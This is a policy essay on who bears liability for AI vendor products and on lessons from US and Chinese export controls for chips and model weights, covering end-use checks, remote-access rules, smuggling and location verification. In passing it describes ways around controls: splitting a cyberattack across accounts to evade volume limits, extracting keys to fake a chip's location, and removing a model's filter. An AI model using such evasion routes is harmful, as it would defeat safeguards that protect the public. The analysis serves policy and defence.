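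Chang's test is persuasive because a customer that merely has an employee click "approve" has still delegated the decision. But the test is an argument for one side of a pending dispute, and Workday's point about configuration is serious because if the insurer chooses the features and sets the threshold, it makes part of the decision itself. California's employment regulations have included a similar definition of an agent since October 2025, so the theory is more secure there than in other states.

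The test applies to safety controls only indirectly. A vendor's filter against weapons advice enforces the vendor's own rule, so the customer hasn't delegated a decision to it. A model that approves or rejects insurance claims is much closer to Workday's software. If the insurer wants to keep control of those decisions, its staff need the time and authority to disagree with the model, but the insurer then also keeps more of the liability.

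### Caps and indemnities in vendor contracts

The law determines whom a victim can sue, but the contract between vendor and customer often determines who finally pays, mainly through caps and indemnities. A cap limits how much one party can owe the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider sues.

The standard terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published for business customers in 2025 limited each party's general liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies also promised, with exceptions, to defend customers against claims that the service or its output infringed intellectual property. OpenAI's promise didn't apply if the customer had disabled or ignored relevant filters or safety features. Microsoft's copyright commitment for the Azure OpenAI Service similarly required customers to keep certain safeguards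 in place. Large customers can negotiate different terms.

These indemnities cover copyright far better than safety. If the insurer's agent pays a false invoice or deletes a client's records, nobody has infringed any intellectual property, so the indemnity doesn't help. For misuse, Anthropic's terms instead required the customer to cover claims that arose from its breach of the usage rules. That fits the principle that liability follows control when a customer deliberately breaks a rule, but it fits less well when an attacker gets past a filter that only the vendor can adjust.

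A low cap can also undo the incentives in the example. Suppose the average loss of €200,000 comes from a 10% yearly chance of a single €2 million fraud, and the insurer pays the vendor €100,000 a year. The insurer's check lowers the chance to 2.5%. A vendor that negligently left out its filter would then expect to owe 2.5% of its €100,000 cap, or €2,500 a year, far less than the filter's €20,000 cost. The cap would have to reach €800,000, eight times the yearly fees, before liability alone made the filter worth running.

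Vendors have other reasons to run filters, including their reputations, so they may still run them when the liability cap is low. But a customer that depends on a particular control shouldn't count on the threat of damages to keep it working. The contract can name the control, set a deadline for fixing it and let the customer leave without penalty if the vendor misses it. Companies already negotiate higher caps for data breaches, and they could do the same for failures of a named safety control. The vendor could reasonably make the higher cap conditional on the insurer keeping its own permission check on, which would give each of them a reason to pay for its part.

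Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than ten thousand enterprise customers, and sees this as the ordinary way for businesses to pass on legal risk. Indemnities work as long as the party that ends up with the risk can afford the losses. A small software company that promises to cover a vendor's losses from a medical injury may go bankrupt.

These terms don't affect an injured person's claim in Europe, because under the directive no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes the victim. If the model was defective, the patient given the wrong dose can claim full compensation from its vendor, whatever liability cap the vendor agreed with the company that built the app.

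## Export control as a precedent

Export control starts before a sale, whereas liability law settles who pays after something has gone wrong. A government can forbid a sale until it has approved the buyer and the purpose, and it can punish the seller if the goods end up elsewhere. The seller usually can't watch what happens after delivery, and neither can an AI vendor that hands over its weights.

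The penalties can be large. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling millions of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without the required US license.

### Licenses, end users and end uses

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the product, the destination, the buyer and the purpose. Even an ordinary product can require a license because of who will receive it (an end-user rule) or what the buyer plans to do, such as build a missile (an end-use rule).

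The exporter can rarely confirm any of this directly. It collects a signed statement from the buyer, checks names against government lists and looks for warning signs. One of BIS's examples is a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. The legal test is "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. A court may infer knowledge from a deliberate refusal to look, so an exporter can't protect itself by asking no questions.

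BIS officers can also visit the buyer, before BIS grants a license or after delivery. These visits, called end-use checks, need the cooperation of the buyer's government. For years China often delayed them. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on a list of buyers BIS couldn't verify, and that after another 60 days the company could face much stricter license requirements. China then allowed more visits because Chinese companies wanted to keep buying American goods, and by December BIS had taken about two dozen of them off the list.

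### Access and possession

An American regulation, 15 CFR 734.18(a)(5), separates holding data from being able to use it. Sending controlled software or technical data abroad is normally an export. It isn't one if the data is unclassified, the sender encrypts it end to end to a high standard, and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "End to end" means the data stays encrypted until it reaches the intended recipient, and no third party, including the cloud company, gets the means to decrypt it. A manufacturer can therefore keep controlled blueprints encrypted this way on a server in Ireland without a license. But if it knowingly gives the key to someone who may not have the blueprints, the law treats that like handing over the blueprints.

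A vendor that ships encrypted weights to a customer's building and releases the key later relies on a similar idea. But the regulation's exception covers sending and storing data, not using it. A server has to decrypt a model to run it, so the vendor can't count on the exception once the key reaches a machine abroad, even if the key stays inside protected hardware.

American rules also long allowed foreigners to use computers they weren't allowed to buy. Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that export rules don't cover computing power provided through the cloud. BIS also took the view that a company could let foreigners use a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download the code. By that reasoning, a company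 doesn't export a model by letting foreigners prompt it through an API.

#### The American rule on remote use

That position became hard to defend for chips because a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best processors could rent them in another country and train the same model. In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from avoiding the shipment restrictions this way. It took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS takes comments until January 19, 2027.

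The rule requires a license if the supplier knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

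Suppose a Japanese data center bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent 800 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The operator needs a license even though no chip moves and the tenant isn't in China, because the rule depends on where the tenant's ultimate parent company is headquartered and also covers changes in the use of existing chips. Renting out 700 would stay below the threshold, unless the operator had another 100 serving Chinese companies at a second site that shares work with the first over a network, since the rule counts such sites together.

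BIS had already used the headquarters test for chip sales. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) describes guidance from May that applied it to subsidiaries worldwide. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold both governments have used to define very large models. So under the rule, Chinese companies can still run models or train small ones on chips abroad, but they now need a license to train a very large one in a single foreign data center.

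#### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Deploying a restricted model on foreign machines would need a license, which would be nearly automatic if the Chinese company used its own cloud abroad. Access through an API, app or website would be exempt, as would small models that run on a user's own device.

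*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) lists three of the draft's criteria for a restricted model, any one of which is enough: training that took at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. An agent can qualify if it breaks a job into 20 or more steps with a given accuracy or can use at least 200 outside tools. A regulator can verify a model's size fairly easily, but rankings and success rates depend on who runs the test.

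The draft does not cover weights that anyone can already download. According to 荣, this exempts the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, which both exceed the size limit, but not ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that comments would close on November 15. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register certain transfers in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by October 22, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

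The ministry justified the controls partly by citing the danger of AI that writes malicious software. But a criminal abroad could get malicious code as easily through an API, which the controls exempt, as from a copy of the model on a foreign server. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to keep the technology in Chinese hands. It leaves the vendor to stop misuse through the API with its own filters.

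#### The American control on weights

The United States briefly had a comparable rule. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added the weights of some advanced models to the list of controlled technology. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. The US government can still restrict a model by other means, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed.

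| Rule | Handing over the chips or weights | Letting foreigners use them remotely | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on advanced chips | License for many countries and for companies with headquarters in China | License above about 760 H100s for companies with headquarters in China | Remote-use rule in force since November 19 |
| US control on closed weights | License above 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | Not covered | Never enforced, now repealed |
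| China's draft on AI models | License for restricted models, unless already public | Not covered | Comments closed, interim registration required |

Both governments have treated possession of a model as more serious than access to it, and both have exempted published weights. For chips, the United States started from the same position but then moved partway toward controlling access, because renting a chip gives the customer nearly everything that owning it would.

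### Approving the buyer in advance

Checking every sale is slow, so BIS also approves some buyers once and lets them receive many shipments. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended this scheme to data centers in October 2024. An approved center could receive chips without an individual license for each order, but it had to accept conditions such as inspections and regular reports. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the center's government also had to promise to keep the technology safe.

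Three months later, BIS revised the scheme for data centers as part of the framework that it has now mostly repealed. Operators relying on approved status should check which provisions remain. Buyers can also lose approval they have had for years. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix lost their Validated End User status and now depend on one-year licenses. Annual licensing lets the US government reconsider regularly, but makes it difficult for factories to plan long term.

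Approving a data center doesn't determine who may use it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and report some large training runs. It had not finalized the proposal by the end of 2025. Instead, customer identification has become a condition of export licenses. A January 2026 rule on selling certain advanced chips to China requires the buyer to screen remote users and the exporter to give BIS a list of those connected with China, Russia and six other places. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

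The same rule also covers models that customers train. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a cloud provider that receives the chips needs BIS's approval to pass weights trained on them to anyone the license doesn't name. An inspector could confirm that the chips are still in the building, but it would be much harder to confirm that nobody has copied the weights.

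### How many chips get through

BIS carries out more than a thousand end-use checks a year, but they cover every kind of product, and in 2025 one officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The share of visits that uncover a problem isn't a good measure of how much gets through, because officers visit buyers they already have reason to doubt. A visit also shows only what was in the building that day.

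The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The true number is unknown, but even the low estimate would fill more than a thousand eight-chip servers.

Court cases provide firmer evidence about individual operations. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Relabeling lets a buyer get past paperwork checks and a quick inspection fairly cheaply.

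Investigators can also trace smuggled chips back from a finished product, because each manufacturer's chips have recognizable features. In October 2024 the Canadian company TechInsights opened a Huawei AI processor and found a part made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to the customer it suspected of passing the parts on.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. The largest recent figure comes from The Information, which published *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The site has reported on more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China that it connects with Huang's personal ties. This figure is the value of the sales, not a count of smuggled chips.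 Until November, most lawyers understood American export rules to allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. BIS now suggests that some of the earlier arrangements were already illegal, which Morrison Foerster considers open to dispute.

### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would reduce the need for visits. The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to report any chips that have moved. Nvidia has built software that lets data centers check the location of their own chips, but using it is optional.

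One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai couldn't appear to be in Singapore, because the distance of about 3,800 kilometers adds at least 38 milliseconds to the round trip. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

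The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, as the TEE.fail attack did with comparable keys, and puts it in another machine near the trusted server. Even a perfect check would only show where the chip is. A chip that stays in Japan could be training a model for a Chinese company, so the remote-use rule also depends on identifying customers.

### From chips to weights

Diverting chips has drawbacks for the smuggler that copying model weights doesn't. If someone takes 100 chips out of a data center, an inspector who counts the servers may notice the empty slots. Copying the weights leaves the original in place. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Chips also wear out and need a great deal of electricity, so a buyer who wants to keep up has to come back to the seller, while someone with a good copy of a model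 doesn't.

Export officials can tolerate some leakage of chips, because each chip they stop still reduces what the other side can compute. But a single leaked copy of a model's weights can supply everybody. This is the best reason for a vendor to treat delivery of usable weights as a decision it can't reverse. Most of the vendor's effort should therefore go into deciding whether to deliver them, because a promise to punish the buyer afterward has limited value once the weights are on the internet.

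A vendor that provides API access to its own model is in a much better position than any exporter to notice a change of use. It can read customers' prompts unless it has agreed not to, while Nvidia learns almost nothing about what customers compute on a chip it has sold. But a penetration tester's request to a model looks just like a criminal's, whereas a bakery's order for advanced computers stands out because bakeries don't need them.

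Thresholds are also less useful for prompts than for chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without crossing the American limit, but training one model across ten separate data centers is slow and difficult. Splitting a cyberattack into 20 requests from 20 accounts barely hinders the attacker, so a limit on each account's volume would do little to stop the attack.

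Other parts of export control carry over. The headquarters test is useful whenever the danger depends on who owns the customer. Anthropic adopted something like it in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from places such as China. The "knowledge" standard is a good model for contracts because it makes a vendor responsible for warnings it chose to ignore without requiring it to know every customer's intentions. Validated End User status resembles the verification programs vendors already run for security testers and laboratories. In both, the customer gets faster access in return for scrutiny it would not otherwise accept.

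A vendor can copy the questions and conditions, but it has no customs officers and can't search a warehouse or send anyone to prison. BIS persuaded China to allow inspections because Chinese companies needed American goods, and a vendor has similar leverage only while the customer still wants the next model. It has almost none over someone who has downloaded open weights. Both governments accepted this when they exempted published models from their controls.

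A sealed server at the customer's site is the arrangement that most resembles a controlled export. The machine has a serial number and a known address, and the vendor can insist on getting it back. Before shipping one, a vendor could reasonably ask who owns the customer, who will use the model and how the customer guards the building, and reserve the right to send an inspector. The inspector should check that the server is still in its rack, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the software still has the fingerprint the vendor approved. Tampering or a changed fingerprint could reveal that the customer had extracted the weights or removed the filter.
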